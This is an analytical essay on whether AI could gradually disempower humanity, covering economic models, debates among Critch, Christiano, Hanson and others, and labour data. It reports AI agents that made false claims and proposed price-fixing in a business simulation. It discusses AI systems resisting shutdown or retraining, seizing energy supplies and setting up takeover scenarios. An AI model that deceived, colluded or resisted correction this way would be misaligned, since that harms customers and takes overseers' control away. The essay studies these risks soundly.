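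Bidders who never meet a client again have little reason to protect their reputation. The vending-machine agents, however, dealt with the same rivals for a whole year. They were instructed to run a profitable business, with no mention of honesty or deceit. Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of the agents' 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims and sometimes for proposals to fix prices. An agent that had recently received such an email from a rival had 65% higher odds of sending one back. But these emails became less common as the year went on, and only 15% of those with a readable summary of the agent's reasoning showed clear intent, so many of the false claims may have been careless. We also can't infer from the experiment whether competition caused the bad conduct, because an agent that runs the only business has no rivals to write to.

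Competition can also favour good behaviour. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed for karma, the points that posts earn on Reddit. The three agents that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places. The two that made the most finished last and had a quarter or more of their posts removed. Nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices. However, punishment did little to change how moderately well-behaved models acted, so any improvement would have to come from people no longer using the models that lose.

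According to *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), studies have repeatedly found that AI agents behave worse when honesty and profit conflict. The bidding and karma experiments fit that finding. Competition probably makes AI systems better at whatever is profitable, and what is profitable depends on whether somebody can detect a harm and charge for it. Buyers can sometimes detect a lie about a watch case, but it is much harder to say who would detect humans gradually losing control over companies, or whom they would charge.

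### Whether people would put up with it

Nobody in these simulated markets could strike or pass a law. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds a similar gap in the gradual disempowerment thesis. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues are right to consider the economy, culture and politics together. But in their account each change drives the next, and he thinks it omits negative feedback, in which damage provokes a reaction that limits the damage.

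Jedlička's evidence comes largely from the history of technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. Jedlička expects future protesters to be better organised, since many of the people AI threatens are highly skilled professionals. He doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, because the European Union's tradition of protecting workers may reduce the harm there and China's government can control how companies deploy AI.

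Fear of AI might also change how AI develops before it becomes very capable. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a break in social life that comes from people anticipating the technology. If enough people expect a disaster and act on that expectation, they could prevent it. But AI could also create a large group of people whose jobs depend on its growth, and he can imagine open conflict between them and the people it has displaced.

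Kulveit and colleagues had already partly answered Jedlička. They consider whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and reply that firms which gain from replacing people would use their money to win over politicians and the public. Jedlička's own examples support them to some extent. He concedes that the early machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The Hollywood writers had some power because the studios still needed scripts from them, and displacement would take that power away.

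A country that protects its workers can also end up in the same position as the haulier who keeps his dispatchers. It can protect nurses and judges fairly easily, since firms abroad can't readily undercut them, but its translators and car makers have to compete with foreign firms. Jedlička is probably right that the path would be more uneven and more violent than Kulveit and colleagues describe. It could still lead to the same outcome, and he accepts that events might follow their account for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

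### Whether loyal AI systems would prevent it

If people can't stop displacement by themselves, AI systems that are loyal to them might help. Several of Critch's readers thought his story assumed disloyal AI systems without saying so. Paul Christiano, for example, asked why a company whose AI systems all served its shareholders would ever stop benefiting them. Another reader suggested that people could have obedient AI systems design successors that were better at cooperating. On this view, even an uncooperative system has a reason to make itself cooperative if it sees a small chance that others will too.

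Critch agrees that loyalty helps, but each chief executive in his example is already loyal to its own board, and the problem is that the boards can't reach an agreement with one another. A loyal chief executive will correctly tell its board that dropping the meetings would win customers. Critch therefore thinks an additional researcher would do more good by working on how AI-run companies and countries could bargain than by making single AI systems more obedient, which companies already have commercial reasons to do.

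So the dispute is about whether loyal AI systems could strike the bargain that their owners can't. They could compare thousands of draft agreements overnight, and they might be able to inspect one another's code to check that everyone would comply. But if forty hauliers agreed to keep their dispatchers, the agreement would have to hold even after a new haulier entered the trade without signing it. It would also keep prices high for customers, and a court might well treat it as a cartel. Li and colleagues counted price agreements between AI agents as misaligned partly because competition law forbids them.

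Firms' AI systems would need to communicate to negotiate a slower pace of replacement, which is in some tension with safety through rivalry. Drexler's designs let AI systems communicate only through a few narrow channels, so that they can't plot together. Governments could allow open negotiations and forbid secret ones, but only if they could tell them apart. With supervision, loyal AI systems could probably agree on a slower pace for a handful of large firms, as in Critch's story of the boards. They would be much less likely to succeed in a trade that anyone can enter, and they would be little use to a dispatcher who owns nothing for them to manage.

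## The case that owners with loyal AI agents keep their share

People as a group own nearly all the world's companies, land and machines. If AI systems do the work on that property, the proceeds still belong to its owners. People could then lose almost all their income from work and still keep their share of wealth, and with it a good deal of power over what the economy produces. Even if this is right, it only means that people as a group would keep what they already own, which wouldn't help those who own nothing.

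### Why an obedient firm would stop paying its owners

Paul Christiano raised this objection to Critch's story of automated companies that trade with one another and leave people without food or oxygen. He agreed that a company loyal to its shareholders would automate everything, join the same network of trade and produce about as efficiently as it could, but he couldn't see why it would then stop paying those shareholders. Competition might force companies to reinvest most of what they earn, but that doesn't determine who eventually gets the money.

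Suppose an automated haulage firm earns 10 million a year. Its rivals reinvest everything, so it reinvests 9.9 million and pays its owners 100,000. The owners receive little now, but their firm grows almost as fast as any other, and they can ask for more whenever they like. Critch's story comes true only if the firm refuses them at some point or they never ask.

Christiano found it just as puzzling that factories in the story still get their electricity while people can't get oxygen. He thought that if the machines were working for people, they would put as much effort into securing oxygen as into securing electricity.

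Critch answered that no chief executive has to rebel, since the boards themselves ask for less oversight. Christiano thought an agent is plainly disloyal if it keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board members care about, or if it takes your property and won't return it when you ask. If he is right, researchers should try to make individual AI systems more loyal, which was his own line of work.

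He is probably right that outright refusal would be a failure of loyalty. But an agent can be loyal to shareholders and still harm them. Another participant pointed out that companies mostly pursue a higher share price, which isn't the same as the good of their shareholders. A woman who owns a thousandth of a chemical company and lives downstream from its plant may lose more from the pollution than she gains in dividends. The company's AI agent serves her interests as an investor, but nobody has told it to protect her from the pollution.

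### Copying whatever a rival does

Christiano's confidence rests on a principle he set out two years earlier in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. In these games, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself.

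Christiano's version is about influence over the long-run future. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI system might use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable one to gain a similar amount. They could decide later how to use that influence. This is plausible because many goals are served by the same early steps. An AI system that wants bridges and a family that wants a comfortable future would both begin by buying computers and making useful allies.

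Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI system controls the other 1%. The people could be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI system. If every group can do whatever the AI system does, all hundred parties are in the same position, so each should end up with about 1% of the influence on average, and people would keep 99%. They wouldn't have to understand the winning strategy themselves, as long as their own AI agents could find it and carry it out.

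The symmetry can fail in several ways. One reader objected that people sometimes won't approve a strategy they can't understand. A pension fund's agent might recommend selling all its farmland to buy something no trustee understands, and the trustees might reasonably refuse. An AI system that answers to nobody would go ahead. A party without a biological body could also release a lethal virus, a strategy no group of people could safely copy. Another defender of the principle therefore added the conditions that people save rather than spend and that they can survive weapons that are easier to use than to stop.

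### What it costs to go on caring about people

Strategy-stealing also requires that groups can care about people without falling far behind those that don't. Christiano cited an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, who considered the most extreme contest he could think of, a race to settle the universe.

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and spend nothing on happiness. The Eudaimonians can keep the Locusts from taking nearly everything by expanding just as ruthlessly until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then spending on happy lives.

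Until then, the Eudaimonians' only disadvantage is that their probes carry some extra instructions. Both civilisations would send out self-copying probes, each needing an enormous store of data to navigate and build more probes. Shulman guessed that an order to create good lives later would add perhaps a billionth to this store. Because data would be a small part of the probe's mass, the order might slow the probe by only a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would trail them by a hundredth of a light-year, which light crosses in less than four days. Chance differences in the spacing of stars would affect their progress much more.

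Shulman's argument depends on two further facts. First, the race ends, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. In an endless universe, even a difference of a trillionth would eventually be decisive. Second, digital records can be copied with error correction, so the order would be much less likely to mutate than a gene. The economist Robin Hanson accepted the reasoning but noted that competing that hard for so long and then stopping takes a great deal of foresight and self-control.

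The example is unusually favorable to the Eudaimonians because their probes have nobody to feed on the way. On Earth, people need food and warmth throughout the transition. In a later debate about gradual disempowerment, one commenter put the current cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output. Another replied that living as comfortably as today would take closer to 100%. Both costs would become small if AI made the economy a hundred times larger, but neither is small in the early years, when land might earn more from solar panels and computers than from farming.

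Owners would also give up some growth by consuming part of their income. Christiano estimated that if most people saved 99% of their income and one person saved 95%, her share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. He thought taxes and wars redistribute wealth much faster than that.

### Relying on law instead of shared values

A loyal agent can't do much for an owner if nobody respects her property. Hanson thinks people should worry less about what AI systems want and more about whether they keep the law. In a 2009 blog post, he compared the distant future, when robots are far more capable than people, to a country someone might retire to. A pensioner needs her new neighbours to sell things she likes at low prices and leave her savings alone, whether or not they share her values.

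Hanson developed the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that people couldn't expect to survive in the long run under a powerful AI system that was merely indifferent to them. Hanson pointed to horses, most of which couldn't earn enough to cover their upkeep once cars arrived. People, unlike horses, can own things. Since interest rates had long been high and typical wages were far above subsistence, he thought that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of our descendants alive. Richer AI systems might still outbid them for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. People who worry about this should hope that AI systems have different tastes from ours, because they would then compete with us less for the same things.

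Hanson's safeguard against the remaining threats, war and theft, is for people and AI systems to live intermingled and settle disputes through the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as possible. He is relying on AI systems to uphold the law towards people because they need it among themselves. This incentive is real, but it may not be enough. Colonial settlers often respected one another's title deeds while taking land from the people who already lived there.

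Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a more formal case that doesn't assume AI systems are loyal. Under current law, a company owns its AI system and will want to shut it down or retrain it if the system's goals turn out wrong. A capable system has reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein think each side will do best by disabling the other, even though both would prefer peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that led Critch's boards to drop their meetings.

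A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, since a successful attack might leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. So Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People could then offer an AI system computing power in return for, say, a cure for a cancer. Each exchange would be small enough for a court to enforce. Both sides would gain from these exchanges, and would lose all future ones by fighting.

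The numbers below are invented to show how this works. Each pair gives the payoff to people, then to the AI system.

| Outcome | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3, 3 | 10, 10 |
| Only people attack | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Only the AI system attacks | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Both attack | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or attacks (1 rather than 0). With trade, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it (10 rather than 4), but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1 rather than 0). Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and each side still needs some reason to trust the other.

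People's share also depends on their having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein, like Foresight Institute, think people could have something to sell even if AI systems did every job more efficiently. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it. An AI system might likewise pay people to look after its servers so that it can use its scarce computer chips for something more valuable.

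Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade can fail to protect people. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI system that is short of chips can hire people without using up what it lacks. But people do need energy, so an AI system that is short of energy would be competing with every person for it. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such a system would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. Whether trade protects people could therefore depend on which resource is scarce, and that could change from one decade to the next.

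Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves freely, because either could upset the balance of power, and the right to full privacy, because people need to know what AI systems can do. These limits conflict with Hanson's advice to treat people and AI systems alike. Hanson also expects people and AI systems to keep the peace together, while Salib and Goldstein rely mainly on courts that people run. Their model assumes that legal rules influence what both sides do, and they acknowledge that realists in international relations deny that law influences states in this way, since no world government can enforce it.

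Property rights for AI systems create a further problem for owners, because a system that can own things can save and invest. The human share of wealth could then fall even if nobody broke a contract. Some critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis are less worried partly because they expect governments to deny AI systems strong property rights until people can trust them. Salib and Goldstein want to grant such rights to systems whose goals conflict with ours, which may bring peace but reduce the human share.

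### Who wins in the early years

Critch conceded that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried that people might lose control before then. Actors who care only about growth could pull ahead early, while governments and companies are still deciding how much control to keep over their machines.

He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a faction begins to put efficiency first. The change is so slight that the leaders of A and B don't meet to regulate it. The faction's fully automated companies make A more productive, and B feels threatened. By then A's leaders can't restrain the faction, so B lets a similar faction grow. Throughout, the factions' AI systems stay loyal to people who don't care whether humanity survives.

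Christiano asked why the faction would pull ahead of people who care about human flourishing but invest just as hard. Critch replied that the easiest way for such people to gain influence would often be to copy the faction's companies or buy shares in them. Their money would then help spread the faction's way of doing things. He also thought companies with one simple aim could cooperate with one another more easily than countries with complicated values could.

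Christiano disagreed, arguing that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival for nothing would lose business. Competition therefore rewards firms that look after their own profits, which is also what their owners want. Critch said that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less when both would gain. But this doesn't show that they would cooperate against their owners, so Christiano's argument seems stronger here. Critch's point about timing is stronger. A faction with a brief lead could use it to write permissive rules, and firms that prefer more human control would then have to compete under them.

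Shulman joined the exchange and argued that governments could prevent this. A few great powers hold much of the world's wealth and even more of its AI industry. Loyal AI advisers would warn their leaders that unregulated AI was about to kill them along with everyone else. These governments have invaded small countries over much smaller threats, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He thought they were few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to accept slower growth while staying ahead of everyone else.

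He acknowledged that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. That seems more likely now, given how closely open-weight models trail the leading models, although the great powers still have far more computing power. Critch put at least a 10% chance on rival cultures giving up control step by step until humanity died out this century, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power.

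One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* reduced the worry to a contest between two teams of people and AI systems, both run by people at the start. Team A tells its AI system to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but insists that its people stay in charge. The more powerful team survives. The commenter predicted that Team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in charge.

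A sceptic replied that the contest needn't be winner-takes-all. Team B could also improve its instruction by asking its AI system to make the *people* as powerful as possible in the long run. A loyal system could then compete exactly as Team A's does and let people decide later how to use the winnings. Team B would have almost a 50% chance of winning.

The sceptic then worked out what would happen if loyalty took extra effort. Suppose either team is equally likely to have any lead up to three months, and Team B pauses for a month to make its AI system loyal. Team B now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the pause has a 50% chance of success, Team B wins with a loyal system one time in six. That is much less than one in two, but the pause lowers Team B's chances only once.

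The commenter expected such choices to recur. Each new AI system might need checking before anyone could responsibly trust it, even if it was perfectly loyal, and thorough checks would probably be expensive. A team that simply assumed its system was loyal would move faster. If checking reduced Team B's power relative to Team A's by 1% every week, Team B would have about 59% of its original relative power after a year, whereas a single 10% loss would leave it at 90% indefinitely. How far a careful team falls behind therefore depends largely on whether one round of checking lets people trust later systems.

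### One AI representative each

Kulveit and colleagues recommended developing an AI representative for each person, but Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that these won't be enough to protect everyone. He asks readers to imagine, using made-up numbers, that people hold 60% of the power to act in the world, companies 20% and states 20%. If every person gets a representative, companies and states will surely get them too, and theirs will be better because they can spend more on computing.

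Large companies already hire better lawyers than their customers can. Kulveit thinks AI would widen this gap, because companies now rely on human brains, and a clever customer can sometimes outwit the cleverest person on the other side. She is much less likely to do so if her cheap model faces the best model available, running for as long as it needs. Companies also lose a lot of information as it passes between employees. AI could remove that handicap, but it can't improve one person's brain nearly as much. Kulveit writes that it is probably "easier to upload Google, than to upload you".

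Kulveit thinks limiting everyone to equally capable representatives wouldn't solve the problem. A thousand agents working for one company can share everything they know and follow a single plan, but agents working for a thousand different tenants will have different instructions, some to settle quickly and others to fight the landlord in court. Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of how such differences affect bargaining, and his group had to cut its experiments on the question almost to nothing for lack of money. Until someone runs those experiments, his prediction is a reasonable guess.

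Kulveit's argument is weaker against companies than it looks, because people own companies. If a landlord's AI agents outwit the tenants, the money goes to the landlord's shareholders. That may be very unfair, but it moves wealth between people without reducing the human share. One reader of Kulveit's post asked, as Christiano had asked Critch, why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their shareholders. Kulveit would have to answer that a company can pursue its own ends against its owners' wishes. The case is easier to make for states, because voters don't own shares in a state and can't demand dividends from it.

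Kulveit also objects that economic remedies ignore where people's preferences come from. A loyal representative pursues whatever its owner wants, including what a persuasive AI companion recently taught him to want. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* added that good advice doesn't help people who won't take it. Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have asked any economist about price controls, and the commenter saw no reason to think he would have listened to an AI system either. By the same reasoning, Critch's boards could have excellent advisers and still decide to carry on.

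Kulveit still thinks representatives would help somewhat, and that people would be worse off if only companies and states had them. But he believes people would also need something like a state that is committed to keeping its citizens powerful. One reader proposed a vast public assembly in which the government gives each citizen an equally capable AI representative and the representatives debate under fixed rules. The reader acknowledges that this would work only if the government banned more powerful private agents. The representatives would then depend on the state as much as any property owner does.

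### The premise that divides them

Both sides expect AI systems to do nearly all work better than people, and expect competition to push even the most loyal companies to automate. They agree that people start out owning almost everything, and that keeping people alive would cost a rich economy very little. Critch doesn't dispute Shulman's calculations, and Christiano doesn't deny that governments can blunder into wars.

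Christiano and Critch disagree about whether people can hand over decisions to AI systems as fast as competition requires and still take back control, or the proceeds, whenever they choose. Christiano thinks they can, with little loss, once AI systems are loyal. People's early losses would then be small and would not recur, and owners would keep most of their share. Critch thinks that keeping control will repeatedly put people at a competitive disadvantage, and that those who give it up will pull ahead.

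No experiment has settled this, but automated companies could provide some evidence. Shareholders of a firm whose AI systems have made every decision for several years could vote to double the dividend, or to stop a profitable project they dislike. If the firm complied and kept its customers, that would support Christiano's view. If shareholders no longer understood the firm well enough to know what to ask for, or the firm lost business every time they voted against its AI systems, that would support Critch's view.

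## How fast the human share would fall, and whether the fall is a loss

Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether people could take back the proceeds of automated companies whenever they chose. Even if Christiano is right and no AI system ever refuses its owner anything, the human share of wealth could fall. People spend part of what they own on food, housing and holidays, while an AI-run holding can reinvest everything it earns.

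### What spending does to a share

Suppose people own 90 units of wealth and AI-run holdings own 10. Both earn a return of 10% a year. People spend 5% of their wealth each year, so it grows at 5%. AI-run holdings spend nothing, so they grow at 10%.

Write H for human wealth, M for AI-run wealth, r for the return, p for the fraction that people spend and t for the number of years. If everything grows continuously, then

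H = 90 × e^((r − p)t) and M = 10 × e^(rt), so H/M = 9 × e^(−pt).

The return cancels out, so the ratio of human to AI-run wealth shrinks at the rate p. The human share reaches 50% when the ratio has fallen from 9 to 1, which takes ln 9 / p years, or about 44 years when p is 5%. It reaches 10% after another 44 years, when the ratio has fallen to one ninth. In year 44 each side owns 810 units, so people own half of the total but are nine times as rich as when they owned 90%.

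The return doesn't affect how fast the share falls, but it does decide whether people also suffer an absolute loss.

| Return on human wealth | Return on AI-run wealth | Spent each year | Human share reaches 50% | Human share reaches 10% | Human wealth when the share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | year 44 | year 88 | 9 times the start |
| 3% | 3% | 5% | year 44 | year 88 | 0.4 times the start |
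| 10% | 12% | 5% | year 31 | year 63 | 5 times the start |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | year 220 | year 439 | 390 million times the start |

With a 3% return, people spend more than they earn and end up poorer. In the last row, thrift delays the 50% mark for more than two centuries, but no economy could plausibly grow at that pace for so long. Land or energy would run short and returns would drop long before year 220.

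These declines are much faster than the one Christiano estimated, in which a spender lost about half her share while the economy grew 10,000-fold. His spender used 5% of her income, while someone who spends 5% of her wealth when it earns 10% uses half of her income.

The fraction p counts only what people spend beyond their wages. A family with savings of 1,000,000 that earns 60,000 and spends 60,000 has a p of zero. If both parents lose their jobs and the family keeps spending the same amount, its p is 6%. So the times in the table are counted from when wages stop covering what people spend.

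p does not have to stay constant either. Suppose people go on spending the 4.5 units a year that they spent at the start, however rich they become. At a 10% return, spending 4.5 units a year forever is equivalent to giving up 45 units on the first day. The other 45 grow as fast as the 10 run by AI, so the human share settles at 45 out of 55, or 82%. Shulman's colonists kept their share in a similar way, by putting off nearly all their spending. But people who get nine times richer usually want bigger houses and better medicine, so p would probably fall more slowly than this as they grew richer.

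All of this assumes that the 10 units are outside human control. If they belong to a woman whose AI agent reinvests for her and would hand over the money whenever she asked, humans own 100% of the wealth throughout. She and other savers would own 90% of it by year 88, and people who spend would own the rest. That would be a serious inequality between people, but no wealth would have passed to AI systems.

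People can also lose control of wealth they still own. If owners lost effective control of 2% of human wealth each year, because heirs stopped reading the reports or shareholders no longer knew what to ask for, the human share would fall from 90% to 50% in 29 years even if people spent nothing. With the 5% spending as well, it would take 17 years. A levy on AI-run holdings could offset both effects. In these examples, a small yearly loss of control reduces the human share more than ordinary spending does, which makes Critch's worry the more urgent one.

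### Which investors markets favour

Economists have long argued about which investors end up with the money. In the 1950s Milton Friedman and others claimed that markets work like natural selection, so businesses that happen to make good decisions prosper and the rest lose their resources. Lawrence Blume and David Easley named this the market selection hypothesis and worked out when it holds.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies economies with complete markets, where people can insure against or bet on every possible outcome. Whether someone survives in such an economy depends only on the accuracy of her beliefs and on her discount factor (how much she cares about next year compared with this year), not on what she wants to buy.

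Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, show why with a simple economy that can be in one of two states each year. Each trader spends a fixed fraction of her wealth and bets the rest on the two states according to how likely she thinks each is.

Suppose the first state comes up 60% of the time. Ann knows this, but Ben thinks the odds are even. Ann's wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when the first state comes up, and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when the second does. Over many years, Ann gains on Ben by an average of about 2% a year.

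If both spend the same fraction of their wealth, Ann ends up with nearly everything. But if Ann spends 5% a year and Ben spends 2%, Ben gains about 3% a year by spending less, which is more than the 2% he loses by misjudging the odds. Ben then ends up with nearly everything, even though he is still wrong about the odds. Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a survival index, the logarithm of a trader's discount factor minus a measure of the error in the trader's beliefs. Traders disappear if someone else has a higher index.

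The example with 90 and 10 units is the case in which both sides have the same beliefs and one is far more patient. (The model doesn't quite allow AI-run holdings that spend nothing, because every trader in it values the present at least a little more than the future.)

This is partly good news for people with loyal AI agents. An agent as clever as anyone else's can correct its owner's beliefs, and she won't lose out in the market for caring about her grandchildren instead of bridges. But the agent can't make her patient unless she lets it overrule her when she wants to spend.

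The result has conditions, and an economy transformed by AI would probably break several of them. Blume and Easley assume that the total amount to consume stays within fixed bounds, so a trader whose share falls toward zero ends up with almost nothing. In a growing economy, someone's share can shrink while her consumption rises every year. They also show that in a fast-growing economy, a trader's survival depends partly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to that trader. People who expect to be rich later have less reason to save now if a second house would mean little to them. An AI system that valued each additional bridge nearly as much as the first would keep investing, which would favour it even if it were no more patient than they were.

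The result can also fail when markets are incomplete. If overly optimistic traders push up the price of shares, well-informed traders may sensibly save less, and this can drive them out of the market. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy full insurance against a badly managed transition to AI. It is doubtful that completing them would help. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) looks for circumstances in which restricting trade would be better when people's beliefs differ.

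Selection among firms may be worse for owners than selection among investors. Blume and Easley describe a study by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner of firms with uncertain earnings. A firm that maximises the value of its dividends will almost certainly fail eventually, because it pays out money it could have kept for bad years. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting indefinitely. If they can attract investors, nearly all the firms left after a long time will be ones that didn't put their owners' dividends first, even though no firm disobeyed anyone. If AI-run companies went through the same process, the survivors might well be the ones that paid people least.

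### How slowly mistaken investors lose

Knowing who eventually wins doesn't help much if it takes centuries. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models a market in which some investors are wrong about how fast the economy grows. If investors are otherwise alike, the mistaken ones eventually disappear, but with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". With even a slight difference in preferences, an investor who is badly and permanently wrong can take over the market instead.

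Easley and Yang's *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices* quantifies a related case, in which one investor dislikes losses so much that he stays out of stocks and a more conventional investor gradually pulls ahead. After 100 years, he still has, on average, more than half of his original share of wealth. If his share shrank at a steady rate, that would be a decline of less than 0.7% a year. A 2% difference in patience is enough for him to take over instead.

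Both models suggest that poor investment decisions alone would reduce people's share only slowly, and that differences in how much people save matter more. But their numbers come from markets where people trade with each other. The gap between a cautious investor and a bold one may be tiny compared with the gap between a person and an AI system that can read every company's accounts in an afternoon. If such a system's returns were two percentage points higher than people's, the effect would be the one shown in the third row of the table, and the share held by people who refused to use AI agents would shrink much faster than that of Easley and Yang's cautious investor.

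### How fast pay could lose ground

The human share of income from work could fall far more quickly than the human share of wealth. Imagine an economy in which 90 people work alongside AI systems that do the work of 10 more, and every worker, human or not, brings in the same amount. If the AI workforce grows by 50% a year, the human share of this income falls from 90% to half in about five and a half years and to about a tenth after eleven, even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut.

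The 50% is invented, and the example assumes AI systems that can do everything a person can, which today's models can't. It is also too optimistic about pay, because growing numbers of AI workers would probably drive down the price of an hour's work. But it shows why the two shares could fall at such different speeds. The growth of the AI workforce depends on how fast companies can build and run computers, while the human share of wealth depends on spending and control. Wages could fall from 60% of a country's income to almost none in a decade or two, and its people would then have to start living off their wealth.

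### What has happened to jobs so far

Employment data don't show such a fall yet. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records from the company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%.

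Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of other young workers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

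Several details fit the idea that AI is replacing beginners. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from young people leaving their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay has hardly changed.

If firms stopped hiring beginners but kept everyone else until retirement, the human share of income from work would fall gradually. With working lives of forty years, employment would shrink by about 2.5% of its starting level each year. Dismissals are what to watch for, because they could make the fall much faster.

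Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and don't claim that AI caused what they found. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, and it is wider in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The ADP sample leans towards large firms and exposed occupations, and includes only firms that survived the whole period. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues published earlier figures, Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis of AI displacement flawed.

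Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They think remote work makes beginners less attractive to hire because managers find it harder to supervise and train people they rarely see. Occupations rank similarly on exposure to AI and suitability for remote work, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Unlike carpenters, for example, financial analysts can work from home, and they can also get much more help from a language model.

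Lambert and Schindler first tested each explanation separately. By 2025, the share of beginners among new hires was about five percentage points lower in occupations with high exposure to AI than in those with low exposure. Occupations well suited to remote work showed a drop of about the same size. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero. They also found that firms and regions whose job advertisements offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire relatively fewer beginners. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, in the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. Joshua Mask, in a working paper that Temple University (2026) describes, also attributes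 the decline to remote work and finds no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

The timing is hard to explain by AI alone. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their gap remains when they control for remote work with data from Lambert and Schindler, and that it kept widening into 2026. The two teams also measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues track the number of young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler track the share of new hires who are beginners. Lambert and Schindler say their results concern only junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and don't rule out large effects of AI on jobs.

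Remote work may have started the decline, and AI may since have added to it. Forked Lightning suggests that the two are linked, because moving junior jobs online put routine office tasks into a form that machines could read. A task that a beginner receives as a written message and returns as a file is easier to hand to an AI system than one she learns by sitting next to her boss.

Whichever explanation is right, young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce and earn less than most, so their trouble can hardly have changed the human share of income from work by much. The evidence is more useful as a sign of how displacement could begin, with firms hiring fewer beginners while experienced staff notice no change. If remote work is the cause, better management can probably fix the problem, but if AI is the cause, the problem is more likely to spread to more senior workers as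 the models improve.

### Where a smaller share buys less

In the first example, people hold 10% of all wealth after 88 years and are 81 times richer than at the start. Whether they have lost anything depends on what they want to buy.

People can buy 81 times as many clothes, films and medicines if machines can make more of these at the same cost. But the supply of land is fixed. If every owner, human or AI, bids the same fraction of its wealth for land, the price of land rises 729-fold by year 88, in line with total wealth. People can then afford only a ninth as much land as before, because their share of total wealth has fallen to a ninth of what it was.

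Other resources fall in between. People keep the same amount of a resource only if its supply grows by at least the factor by which their share of wealth shrinks. In the example, supply would have to grow 1.8-fold by year 44 and ninefold by year 88. The supply of electricity might easily grow that much, but the supply of fresh water in a dry region, or of flats with a view over the old town, would not.

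AI systems would not necessarily bid for the same things as people. Hanson hopes that their tastes will differ from ours, and a computer does not need a sea view, for example. But it does need electricity, cooling and land, and some of the best sites for solar panels are also good farmland. The overlap seems largest in the things people need most.

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that firms that rely less and less on human customers might let the supply chains for resource-intensive goods decay. This seems less convincing than the worry about competition for resources. A factory that makes insulin stays open if its customers cover its costs, and customers who are 81 times richer can do so more easily than before, even if most of the economy produces other things. The danger comes when the factory's energy and land become so expensive that its customers can't cover the costs.

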